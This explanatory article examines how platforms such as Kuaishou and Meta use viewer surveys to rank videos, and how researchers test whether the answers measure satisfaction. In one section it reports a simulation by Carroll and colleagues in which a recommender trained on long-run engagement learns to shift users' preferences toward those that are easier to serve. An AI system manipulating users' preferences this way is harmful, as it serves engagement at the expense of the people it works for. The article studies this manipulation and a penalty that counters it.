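Li and colleagues adapted the loss from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses that people have compared. The loss falls as the behaviour branch raises the satisfying video's score relative to the other's, and the push is stronger when the behaviour branch separates the videos less clearly than the survey branch does. If the behaviour branch scores both videos 0.5 and the survey branch scores them 0.8 and 0.2, the push is about 7% stronger than if the branches agreed. With a factor as small as 0.1, most of the effect comes from the answers rather than the comparison between branches.

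Kuaishou ranks videos only by the behaviour branch's score. The survey answers influence that score through the correction and the transfer loss, but the score is not a predicted survey answer.

### EASQ's offline and online results

The researchers first tested how well different models ranked videos according to viewers' answers, in two settings on the platform. EASQ put a video with a positive answer first in 47.7% of cases in one setting and 51.1% in the other, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for the best alternative. Google's predictor, rebuilt on Kuaishou's base model, reached 44.6% and 44.9%. Removing any one of EASQ's main components worsened its results, especially removing the LoRA correction.

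They then ran a seven-day live test on 5.1% of the main traffic. The table gives changes relative to Kuaishou's existing ranking.

| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Total watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

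These improvements are small, as is usual for a mature recommender. If the changes are relative and 60 of every 100 answers were "Satisfied" before, a 0.929% increase raises that to about 60.6. "Satisfied" answers and engagement both went up in this test, so they did not conflict.

For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the survey answers contributed. EASQ also added parameters to the model, and a larger model might have improved engagement, and satisfaction along with it, even without surveys. A live comparison with an equally large model trained on randomly shuffled answers would separate the effect of the answers from that of the added parameters.

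### Asking only viewers who stay

The question appears only after a viewer has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Someone who leaves after two seconds has seen too little to judge the video and may be annoyed by the question. Kuaishou also records the skip, so the behaviour branch can learn from it without a survey answer.

But the answers then describe only the people who stayed. In an invented example, Kuaishou shows two videos to 100 people each:

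| | Skip at once | Stay | Satisfied among those who stay | Satisfied among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video C | 70 | 30 | 27 (90%) | 27% |
| Video D | 10 | 90 | 72 (80%) | 72% |

A survey would favour C, while most people would be better off with D. A ranking needs both the survey answers and the chance that a viewer stays. EASQ's behaviour branch probably supplies much of the information about who stays, but its survey branch has no answers about the videos people skipped, so it can't learn what they thought of them. Reweighting cannot help, because the chance of an answer after a quick skip is zero, as it was for songs that LaunchCast never played.

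A skip does not always mean dislike, since some people skip a video just to get fewer like it. Asking a small random sample of people about videos they had just skipped would help distinguish these cases, but it would also cause some irritation.

The trigger also affects how to interpret the live test. Total watch time rose proportionally less than the number of videos viewed, so the average time per video fell by about 0.1% in the first setting and 0.4% in the second. People may have watched slightly shorter videos or skipped more. If they skipped more, their dissatisfaction with the skipped videos would not appear in the survey results.

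Another consequence is that viewers can answer before they have seen much. The question can appear seven seconds into a one-minute video, so a video with a gripping start and a disappointing end may collect "Satisfied" taps. Li and colleagues wanted to measure the immediate experience rather than long-term interests or values, so an early question makes sense for their purpose. But it would miss the regret in Goodrow's example of staying up late, which someone may feel only afterwards.

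### Checking the answers against behaviour

To test whether the answers were valid, the Kuaishou researchers compared them with behaviour. Signals such as viewing and liking were significantly lower on videos that people marked "Dissatisfied" than the same people's averages across all videos, and significantly higher on videos they marked "Satisfied". The researchers call this convergent validity, meaning that two measures of related things agree.

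This is a sensible first test. A button on top of a playing video will attract accidental taps, and some people may tap anything to dismiss the question. If most answers were like that, they would have little relation to viewers' behaviour. Answers that contradicted behaviour everywhere would also be a poor basis for changing a ranking that hundreds of millions of people use.

Part of the agreement may come from what triggers the question, though. Videos with a question have already been watched for several seconds, while the average across all videos presumably includes quick skips. Surveyed videos would then tend to have above-average viewing whatever the answer. The "Dissatisfied" result is more convincing because viewing was below average despite this advantage.

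Agreement with behaviour cannot show that a survey measures something behaviour misses. If people answered a question purely according to how long they had watched, their answers would match watch time perfectly and add nothing. In a 1959 article that the Kuaishou researchers cite, Campbell and Fiske pair tests of whether a measure agrees with others (convergent validation) with tests of whether it is also distinct from others (discriminant validation). Google's comparison of people who had finished the same share of an item is closer to the second kind. Kuaishou could do the same by checking whether survey answers still differ predictably among views with similar watch time, likes and shares.

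### Measuring the error in behaviour-based labels

In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a July 2026 study from Kuaishou, Shao, Yu and colleagues used the questionnaire answers to look for such differences. The company's ranking model normally learns by comparing pairs of videos on several kinds of predicted behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Which video in a pair ranks higher often depends on which behaviour is used.

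The researchers treated the survey answers as approximately true and defined the bias of the behaviour-based labels for a pair as

B = |q − m|

Here q is 1 if the answers favour the first video and 0 if they favour the second, and m is the share of behaviour signals that favour the first. If the answers favour the first video and six of eight signals do too, B is |1 − 0.75| = 0.25. If only two signals do, B is 0.75.

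They also built a model called UAME, which outputs a score and an uncertainty for each video, and trained the uncertainty to be higher for videos on which the behaviour signals disagree. Across three million samples, a pair's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with B. Behaviour was therefore a worse guide to people's answers where the signals conflicted, and the model could identify many of those cases without using their answers.

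Some of this correlation is built into the formula. When the signals split evenly, m and B are both 0.5, whichever video the viewer preferred. When the signals are unanimous, B is 0 or 1, and usually 0 if behaviour is a reasonable guide to preference. However, Shao and colleagues also sorted the pairs into five groups by B and found that average uncertainty rose with each higher group. If nearly all the signals contradict the answer for pairs in the top group, the formula alone would produce low uncertainty there. The steady rise suggests that the uncertainty reflects more than an even split among the signals.

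UAME uses the uncertainty to give conflicting pairs more weight in training. Adding it to EASQ put a video with a positive answer first in 53.1% of cases, up from 48.5%, without any additional survey answers. Better use of behaviour can therefore recover some of what the survey measures. In a seven-day live test against EASQ alone, watch time rose by 0.221% and likes by 1.349%, but the published results do not include survey answers from that test.

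The weighting can help only where the model is uncertain. If someone watches a video to the end, likes it, shares it and is still dissatisfied, the signals agree, so the model is unlikely to be uncertain. The study also has the limits of the questionnaire, so B is unknown for videos people skipped at once and for the 98% of questions nobody answered.

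## Meta: choosing survey questions for video ranking

YouTube asks viewers for star ratings, and Kuaishou asks whether they are satisfied. Meta has asked people whether a post was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, and whether they would come back for more like it. A survey predictor estimates the answer to one question, so its score can be accurate without measuring satisfaction.

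### "Worth your time"

Facebook began asking people "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019. Its post *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) announced that it would use the answers to show people links it predicted they would find worthwhile. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) explains why the company uses surveys: likes, comments and shares can indicate that a post interests people, but people mostly answer surveys separately from their immediate reaction to a post.

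"Worth your time" is a low bar, so the answers barely separate a decent post from an excellent one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, several of whom struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding", much like the verbal scale that Garg and Johari tested on freelancers' clients.

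Some platforms had also tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers correlated with quality measures they already used. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. If a company picks a question because its answers agree with a quality measure, that agreement is not independent evidence that users share the company's idea of quality.

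### Predicting whether a video matches someone's interests

Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which helps rank videos on Facebook Reels, in an engineering post in January 2026. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback* by Lv, Hogg and colleagues, appears in the *Wednesday Poster Session* of RecSys 2025, a conference on recommender systems.

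Meta used to infer a person's interests with rules based on how much they engaged with clusters of related content. Lv and colleagues warn that such rules are easily skewed by the ranking's feedback loop, for instance by treating cooking as an interest of someone who was simply shown many cooking videos.

For UTIS, Meta randomly selects viewing sessions and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reduces the answers to two classes, which makes them easier to model and removes some noise. It also weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse.

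The main ranking model already predicts many kinds of behaviour for each viewer and video. UTIS is a small layer that uses these predictions, along with some features of the viewer and the video, to estimate the probability of a positive survey answer. It might learn, for example, that a likely share is better evidence of an interest match than a likely long view. UTIS can learn from few survey answers because the main model has already done most of the learning. But if two videos have the same predictions and features, they get the same score, even if the viewer would answer differently about them.

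| | Old rules | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of actual matches that the method found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Predicted matches per 1,000 videos | about 370 | about 410 |
| Confirmed matches among them | about 180 | about 260 |

The last two rows follow from the first three. If π is the share of videos that viewers call a match, the errors are the missed matches plus the false alarms:

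1 − accuracy = π(1 − recall) + π × recall × (1 − precision)/precision

Solving this gives a π of about 0.39 for both methods. Someone who predicted "no match" for every video would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. UTIS improves on that 61% by about 11 percentage points, but the rules it replaced were a weak baseline.

In the final ranking, Meta gives videos with a high UTIS score a modest boost and moves those with a low score down. It also uses the scores to help reorder each person's list of inferred interests, and as training labels for some of the models that retrieve candidate videos. Those models learn from predicted answers, so they can inherit any systematic error in UTIS.

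In live tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If these are relative changes and about 39% of answers were high before, about 41% were high afterwards. The engagement increase is surprisingly large, roughly ten times the increase in watch time that Kuaishou measured for EASQ. The two figures may not be comparable, because Meta's post doesn't include the tests' duration, a confidence interval or a definition of engagement.

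Meta describes the model's output as the probability that a user "is satisfied with a video", but in the survey users rated how well a video matched their interests, not how satisfied they were with it. A football fan may say a clip about their club matches their interests very well and still think it was bad.

### Three questions and next-day return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi and colleagues, another group at Meta, compared three survey questions on a large video feed. They put each question to a separate sample in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question they designed asked how "likely or unlikely" people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this." The other two asked how well the video matched the person's interests, in the same words as UTIS, and whether it was worth their time.

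Each question appeared right after a randomly chosen video, whether the person had watched or skipped it. This avoids the gap that quick skips leave in Kuaishou's survey. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for nonresponse, using characteristics such as age, region and activity.

They then tested how much each answer helped predict whether the person would come back the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of past activity, the same day's activity, the video's topic, and the person's reaction to it. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

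| Question added to the model | Answers | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 63,708 | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 0.828 | 0.632 |

Only the return question made a statistically significant difference, and it raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. That is a large gain for one answer about one video, and it is hard to reconcile with another of the study's results, in which an answer of "Unlikely" lowered the predicted chance of returning by an average of 2.1 percentage points. A shift of that size would change the model's yes-or-no prediction only for people whose predicted chance was already near 50%. The shift may be much larger for some people, but the size of the accuracy gain needs confirmation.

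The questions overlap but are not interchangeable. In people's average answers within each type of content, the return question correlated 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest match. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, it correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest match (0.55). The order reversed for topics such as celebrities and fashion, with 0.65 for interest match and 0.51 for "worth your time". Bakhshi and colleagues see this as a strength because the question captures more than one kind of value. It also means that "Likely" may reflect usefulness for one video and subject matter for another, which makes the scores harder to compare across topics.

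### What the return question measures

The return question asks people what they expect to do rather than what they want to do. Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest could honestly say he was very likely to go back for more potato chips, even though he would rather not. The Twitter audit avoided this problem by asking people whether they wanted to be shown similar tweets.

A forecast also depends on habit. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "Very likely" after a mediocre video. The baseline's record of past activity should account for much of this habit among regular users, but less among people with little history, for whom the question improved the AUC most. Those people may predict their own behavior better than the model does. Their answers help predict who will return, but the part of an answer that would be the same for every video can't help decide which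 video to show. Comparing the same person's answers about different videos would help check how much they depend on the video.

The failure of "worth your time" to predict next-day return is also only weak evidence against it. A video that shows someone how to fix a dripping tap may be well worth their time without giving them a reason to come back the next day. The return question has an advantage in this comparison because it asks about the outcome the model has to predict.

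Meta reports that every use of UTIS it tried in ranking improved its main measure of retention, although answers to the same question about interest match did not significantly improve the prediction of who would return. Both can be true because an answer about one video is weak evidence of whether someone will open the app tomorrow, but choosing hundreds of videos that suit them better might still bring them back more often. Testing whether one answer predicts return is therefore a poor way to choose a question for ranking, even for a company that cares only about retention.

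Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had at least one survey predictor that correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the question's wording and on how the platform defined retention. If a company keeps only the questions whose predictors correlate with retention, engagement influences which questions users are asked.

There is some evidence that the return question measures more than engagement. Its mutual information with every engagement signal was below 0.15. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Random answers would also score near zero, but they would not improve predictions of who returns, as these answers did. Together, the two results suggest that people were reporting something the engagement signals did not capture.

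But the threshold of 0.15 is less strict than it looks. If people share 2% of videos, the uncertainty about whether they will share a given one is only about 0.14 bits, so the mutual information could not reach 0.15 even if the survey answer predicted sharing perfectly. Each figure also covers only one signal, and several signals together may reveal much more about the answers. In their 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues wrote that engagement alone could not supply the information in the answers. In the 2026 version, they say only that engagement does not fully capture it, and add that surveys and behavioural records would differ somewhat simply because they are different kinds of measurement.

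### From a predicted answer to a rank

To use the question in ranking, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability. Like UTIS, it relies partly on existing predictions of behaviour. They counted "Likely" and "Very likely" as positive, and "Unlikely" and "Very unlikely" as negative. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse at separating positive from negative answers.

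Leaving out neutral answers changes the probability to the chance of a positive answer among people with a clear opinion. In an invented example, 32 of 100 people give a positive answer about one video, 60 are neutral and 8 give a negative answer. For a second video, the numbers are 64, 20 and 16. Among people with a clear opinion, 80% are positive about each video, so a perfect model would score both at 0.8, although twice as many people expect to return for the second.

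If p is the model's probability, the ranking score is

final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, and 0 otherwise

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, and 0 otherwise

The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it had positive answers, and the lower one so that 60% of those below it had negative answers. About four in ten of the demoted videos therefore had positive answers. Gradual demotion limits the harm, since a video just below the lower threshold is barely demoted. The survey prediction has no effect on videos between the thresholds.

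The weights α and β are adjustable. With invented values of 0.05 and 0.5, four videos might rank as follows:

| Video | Base score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| F | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.78 |
| G | 0.75 | 0.77 | +0.05 | 0.80 |
| H | 0.74 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.79 |

E falls from first place to last. G stays ahead of H, even though G's probability is much lower, because every video above the upper threshold gets the same boost. The prediction mainly moves videos that the model is confident about, and the base score determines the order of the rest.

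In a 14-day live test, the researchers found these significant changes:

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | +0.013% to +0.091% |
| Like rate | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reported content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
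| "Not interested" clicks | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825% | −0.900% to −0.750% |

Bakhshi and colleagues describe the changes both as percentages and as percentage points. Relative percentages make more sense, since the number of sessions per user isn't a percentage. If the changes are relative, the new ranking brought three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the true figure could be from less than one to almost six.

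The declines in reports and "not interested" clicks are larger and more informative about users' experience. People press these buttons deliberately, so the declines are some evidence that the question doesn't only reward compulsive viewing. However, the model's inputs also included indicators of negative feedback, so it may have demoted videos that people tend to report. A model trained on reports could have done that without a survey. Comparing that model with the survey-trained one in a live test would show how much the survey answers added.

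Bakhshi and colleagues narrowed their claims about long-term effects between the preprint and the published version. The preprint presented the work as a way to focus on long-term value and sustained retention. The published version keeps "Long-Term User Value" in the title, but its discussion of limitations now says that next-day predictions and a 14-day test "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". It also repeats an earlier caution that the survey question covers one recommendation and misses the session around it.

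Older experiments collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this caution matters. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. In both cases, a two-week test would probably have shown the opposite of the long-term effect.

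### Checking a ranking with a different question

The published results of the *Retentive Relevance* test do not include any survey answers. The UTIS results do include them, but this is also a problem because Meta trained the model on survey ratings, used its predictions to choose videos, and then reported that ratings had improved. Lv and colleagues likewise list "higher user satisfaction in surveys" among their results.

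The rise does show that the predictor works outside its training data and that Meta gave it enough weight to affect what people saw. But ratings would also rise if the question were a poor measure of satisfaction. Suppose the answer about a video is

q = v + w

where v is how much the viewer valued the video and w is everything else that raises the answer to this question, such as a familiar subject. To keep the example simple, suppose also that v and w vary independently, follow normal distributions, and are equally easy to predict. If the new ranking raises the average answer by Δ, the average value rises by

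Δ × var(v) / [var(v) + var(w)]

If v and w vary equally, half of the improvement is real. If w varies three times as much as v, only a quarter is real, but the survey shows the same increase, Δ. If people valued familiar subjects less than new ones, the average answer could rise while value fell.

A second question that the ranking does not use can help separate these cases. Its answers also reflect things other than value, but if those are unrelated to w, choosing videos with a high w will not raise them. Suppose interest match rises by 0.20 points and "worth your time", on a comparable scale, rises by 0.05. In this simple model, about a quarter of the increase in interest match reflects value. Random assignment already accounts for differences in how generously people answer, because it should give both groups similar mixes of strict and generous raters.

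The second question has to stay out of decisions about the ranking as well as out of training, because it gradually becomes another target if managers use the answers to choose between versions. It should also differ enough from the first question that the same bias is less likely to affect both, since a likeable presenter may improve the answers to almost any question asked right after a video. Asking people the next morning whether they are glad they spent the time watching would be a stronger check, and could catch later regret.

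Answers to broad questions like this rarely change much. In the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, staff from platforms that measure overall satisfaction agreed that most ranking changes have effects too small to detect reliably. A test with 10 million users would be more likely than most to detect them. More specific questions can also work. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. Ranking with those predictions raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%, and answers that a post led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. This is better evidence than the rise in UTIS ratings, because the new predictions came from clicks and the surveys were a separate check.

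Meta has applied the same principle to a newer system that lets people see and edit a list of their inferred interests. Facebook added a chatbot prompt to this control in October 2026, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether videos matched the interests people had declared. It used a different model from the one that had selected the videos, so that the check "does not inherit the admission criterion it evaluates". The second model classified 87.2% of sampled recommendations as on topic.

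That independently checks the subject, but it doesn't show whether people were glad to see the videos. Guo and colleagues found that viewers liked 11.55% of recommendations that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of the others. But viewers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and they spent 10% less time on each. The matching videos may have disappointed them, or they may have decided faster because they knew the subject. Asking a random sample of viewers whether each kind of video was worth their time would help show which explanation is right.

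## Telling a changed preference from a changed rating scale

If people give higher ratings after months with a recommender, the recommender may have found more of what they like, or it may have changed what they like. An induced preference shift is a change in preferences that a recommender causes through what it shows people. People whose preferences have changed this way can answer every survey question sincerely, so adding a second question or surveying a random sample will not reveal the change. Telling it from a scale shift takes evidence that services do not normally collect.

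### A simulated recommender that moves preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which they could see users' preferences directly. Items and preferences are directions on a circle, from 0° to 360°. The value a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite of what the user likes. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items and the user picks one. The chance of picking item x is proportional to

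(share of x in the feed) × exp(β × value of x)

With a high β, users nearly always pick something close to their taste. With a low β, their choices are more random.

The user's preferences then change. Users expect future feeds to exaggerate whatever is most common in the current one. If one kind of item has twice the share of another, they expect eight times as much of it. They tend to adopt preferences that the expected feed would satisfy, but give a weight of 0.9 to the preferences they already have. Someone whose feed is full of crime dramas would gradually come to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like.

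A system trained on long-run engagement has an incentive to shift users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to serve than others. The researchers set β to 4 for users at 270° and to 1 for users at 80°. If a feed contained equal amounts of everything, the formula would give an average value of about 0.86 per chosen item at 270° and 0.45 at 80°. Users started at around 130° and, with a random feed, tended to drift to the nearer point, 80°. A recommender that learned to maximise total engagement over many steps drove them to 270°. A short-sighted recommender, which maximised only the engagement from the next choice, had the same effect to a lesser degree.

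The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences: the ones they had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
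| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

If these users rated items honestly, the long-run recommender without a penalty would get the highest ratings. People judge an item by the preferences they have when they rate it, so these users would rate the items highly even though the same items were worth nothing by their initial preferences.

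The penalty works as follows. Let R, R₀ and Rₙ be the totals in the three columns. The recommender maximises

R − ν₁(R − R₀) − ν₂(R − Rₙ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. With both at 1/3, this becomes (R + R₀ + Rₙ)/3, which gives the three sets of preferences equal weight, as the researchers did. The recommender then does best with items that a user would have valued under all three.

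The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would consider slight. The penalised long-run recommender also chose items that suited users' initial preferences better than the preferences they had by then.

Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real platform, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. To do this, they had to assume they knew the formula linking preferences to choices. This assumption plays the same role as a fixed rating scale, since without it they couldn't tell whether a change in choices came from a change in preferences or in how people act on them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's score. For a long-run recommender without a penalty,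 trained on simulated users, it estimated a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36.

### Choosing a baseline

Choosing either baseline means judging which changes are acceptable. If initial preferences are the standard, a listener who comes to love jazz counts as a problem. The random feed allows for some change, but it also influences people, because it exposes them to whatever the catalogue has most of, which depends on what creators found worth making. A chronological feed or recommendations from friends would give another standard. Data can show how much people's preferences would differ between two feeds, but not which feed should be the baseline.

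Carroll and colleagues chose the random feed as a practical substitute for an ideal they could not test, a user who knows all the available content and fully controls how their preferences develop. *Recognising the importance of preference change* raises a problem for such ideals. Many theories equate a person's real interests with what they would want with full information and time to reflect. But favouring one's reflective judgements is itself a preference about preferences, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

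*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that the baseline should therefore depend on the user. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a kind of film but wishes they didn't. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that never showed him a mushroom recipe would score well against his initial preferences but leave him with a dislike he wants to lose. People also care about how their preferences change. A person might be glad to acquire a taste for opera from a friend or a course, but object to acquiring it from a feed designed to keep them watching.

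This seems right as an account of what makes a shift welcome, but it does not solve the measurement problem. Meta-preferences are hard to infer from clicks, so a service would mostly have to ask people about them, and the answers can change meaning like any other rating. *Recognising the importance of preference change* also concedes that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then shift their preferences with their apparent approval. It adds that a weak wish to like something else should not automatically override a strong liking.

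### What experiments on people have found

The size of a simulated shift depends heavily on how the modeller expects people to respond. In a model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, an opinion x lies between −1 and 1, and a user who consumes a recommended item u moves to

new x = α × (initial x) + β × (current x) + (1 − α − β) × u

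In the model, if a user always accepts the same recommendation, their opinion settles at η × (initial opinion) + (1 − η) × u, where u is the item's position and η = α/(1 − β). If a user starts at −1 and keeps receiving items at +1, their opinion settles at −0.33, still on the original side, when α and β are both 0.4. It settles at +0.5 when both are 0.2. Users who gradually stop consuming return to −1 because the model assumes that outside influences pull them back. These outcomes are not evidence about actual users.

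Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a large test with people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four studies, participants saw a first video and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations. For a random half of participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others, two took each side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before and again straight afterwards, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

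The slanted recommendations clearly affected what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. In one of the studies, moderates who started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site, where the average time spent was 23 minutes.

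Attitudes hardly moved. Most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the same minimum-wage study, where conservatives became 0.03 more conservative on the index and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The three studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so the null results suggest that any effects were small. For conservatives in the gun-control study, the 95% interval reached only 0.04, which is equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question in the index.

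The choice of first video affected moderates' attitudes, which suggests that the index could register a change. But the effect was detectable only when slanted recommendations followed. This hints that the recommendations contributed, though a significant result in one group and not in another does not establish that the effect differed between the groups.

In the fourth study, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed about the same. Growing extremity had no detectable effect, but the political slant of the sequence, liberal or conservative, did affect moderates.

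Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects from months of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also did not adapt to a person's viewing history. They describe earlier experiments on social media as mixed, with some finding that it polarised people and other large ones finding no effect. One of these experiments, by Haroon and colleagues, followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. Nudging the recommendations toward balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

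The experiments and the simulation address different questions, so their results do not conflict. Carroll and colleagues show that if feeds change people's preferences and some preferences are more profitable, a system can learn to exploit this without anyone intending it. They chose a setting in which that would happen. In the YouTube-style studies, no algorithm was learning to influence people, and the outcome was an opinion about public policy, which may be harder to change than a liking for dramas. Those studies establish that one session of slanted recommendations has little immediate effect on most people's views on these two issues. An experiment that covered both questions would randomly assign people to a live, learning recommender for months and measure their tastes throughout.

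Even that experiment would need to check whether participants still use the answer scale in the same way. Someone who has just watched videos of several angry activists may consider her own position moderate and choose a milder answer than before, even if her opinion has moved toward theirs. The two changes could cancel out, so that the experiment appears to show no effect. Random assignment would not prevent this, because only one group would have seen so many of these videos.

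### Rating the same items again

The simplest check is to ask people to rate the same items twice. This rules out one explanation, that the average rose because people rated different items the second time. The service should choose the items at random, as in the Yahoo! Music study, and hide its predicted ratings, because seeing them would pull people's answers toward the predictions.

People don't always give the same item the same rating, even when nothing has changed. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films more than once and found root mean squared differences between 0.557 and 0.8156 stars. If the two ratings of a film are equally noisy and their errors are independent, each has a typical error of 0.39 to 0.58 stars (the difference divided by √2). *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people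 rated film trailers repeatedly. Only 35% gave constant ratings, while about half used two different answers and 15% used three or more.

A one-star change for a single film is therefore about 1.2 to 1.8 times the usual difference between two ratings, which is weak evidence of a real change. Averaging over 20 films reduces the noise to between 0.12 and 0.18 stars, so a one-star change in the average stands out clearly.

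Differences between ratings made a day apart are mostly noise, although people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After three months, the differences also include any real change in the person. Suppose the typical difference is 0.6 stars after a day and 0.8 after three months. If noise and change are independent, the typical change is √(0.8² − 0.6²), or about 0.53 stars.

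A changed rating could reflect a change in opinion or in how the person uses the scale. When MovieLens members re-rated films after a median of three years, it was still unclear which had changed, because re-rating holds only the film constant. Telling the two apart requires something that holds the opinion constant.

### Anchoring vignettes

Political scientists and health researchers faced a similar problem when they compared countries. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) quote the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, where people live longest in India but report the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Comparing these answers directly would wrongly suggest that Bihar is the healthier state.

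One solution is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Everyone rates the same invented people, so any differences in those ratings must come from how respondents use the scale. The method rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means people apply the same standards to the invented person as to themselves. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands the description in the same way, apart from random error.

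King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say. The respondents also rated how much say five invented people who lacked clean drinking water had. One of them, Moses, cannot vote, believes nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the invented people, Mexico ranked above China.

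With two vignettes, the correction needs little mathematics. Suppose a person turns an actual level μ into an answer y by stretching and shifting it:

y = τ₁ + τ₂μ

If the lower vignette has a level of 0 and the higher one a level of 1, the person's ratings of them are z₁ = τ₁ and z₂ = τ₁ + τ₂. Solving for the actual level gives

μ = (y − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁)

The answer has meaning only relative to the two vignette ratings. King and colleagues used this method to compare different people, but it can also compare one person's answers on two dates.

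### A worked example with dramas

In an invented example, a user rates ten dramas on a slider from 1 to 5, and the average is 3. Three months later the user rates them again, and the average is 4. Both times, the user also rates a fixed description: "Sam was interested for most of the film, got bored toward the end, and has hardly thought about it since. If you had felt like Sam, what would you give the film?" The rating for this description rises from 3 to 3.8.

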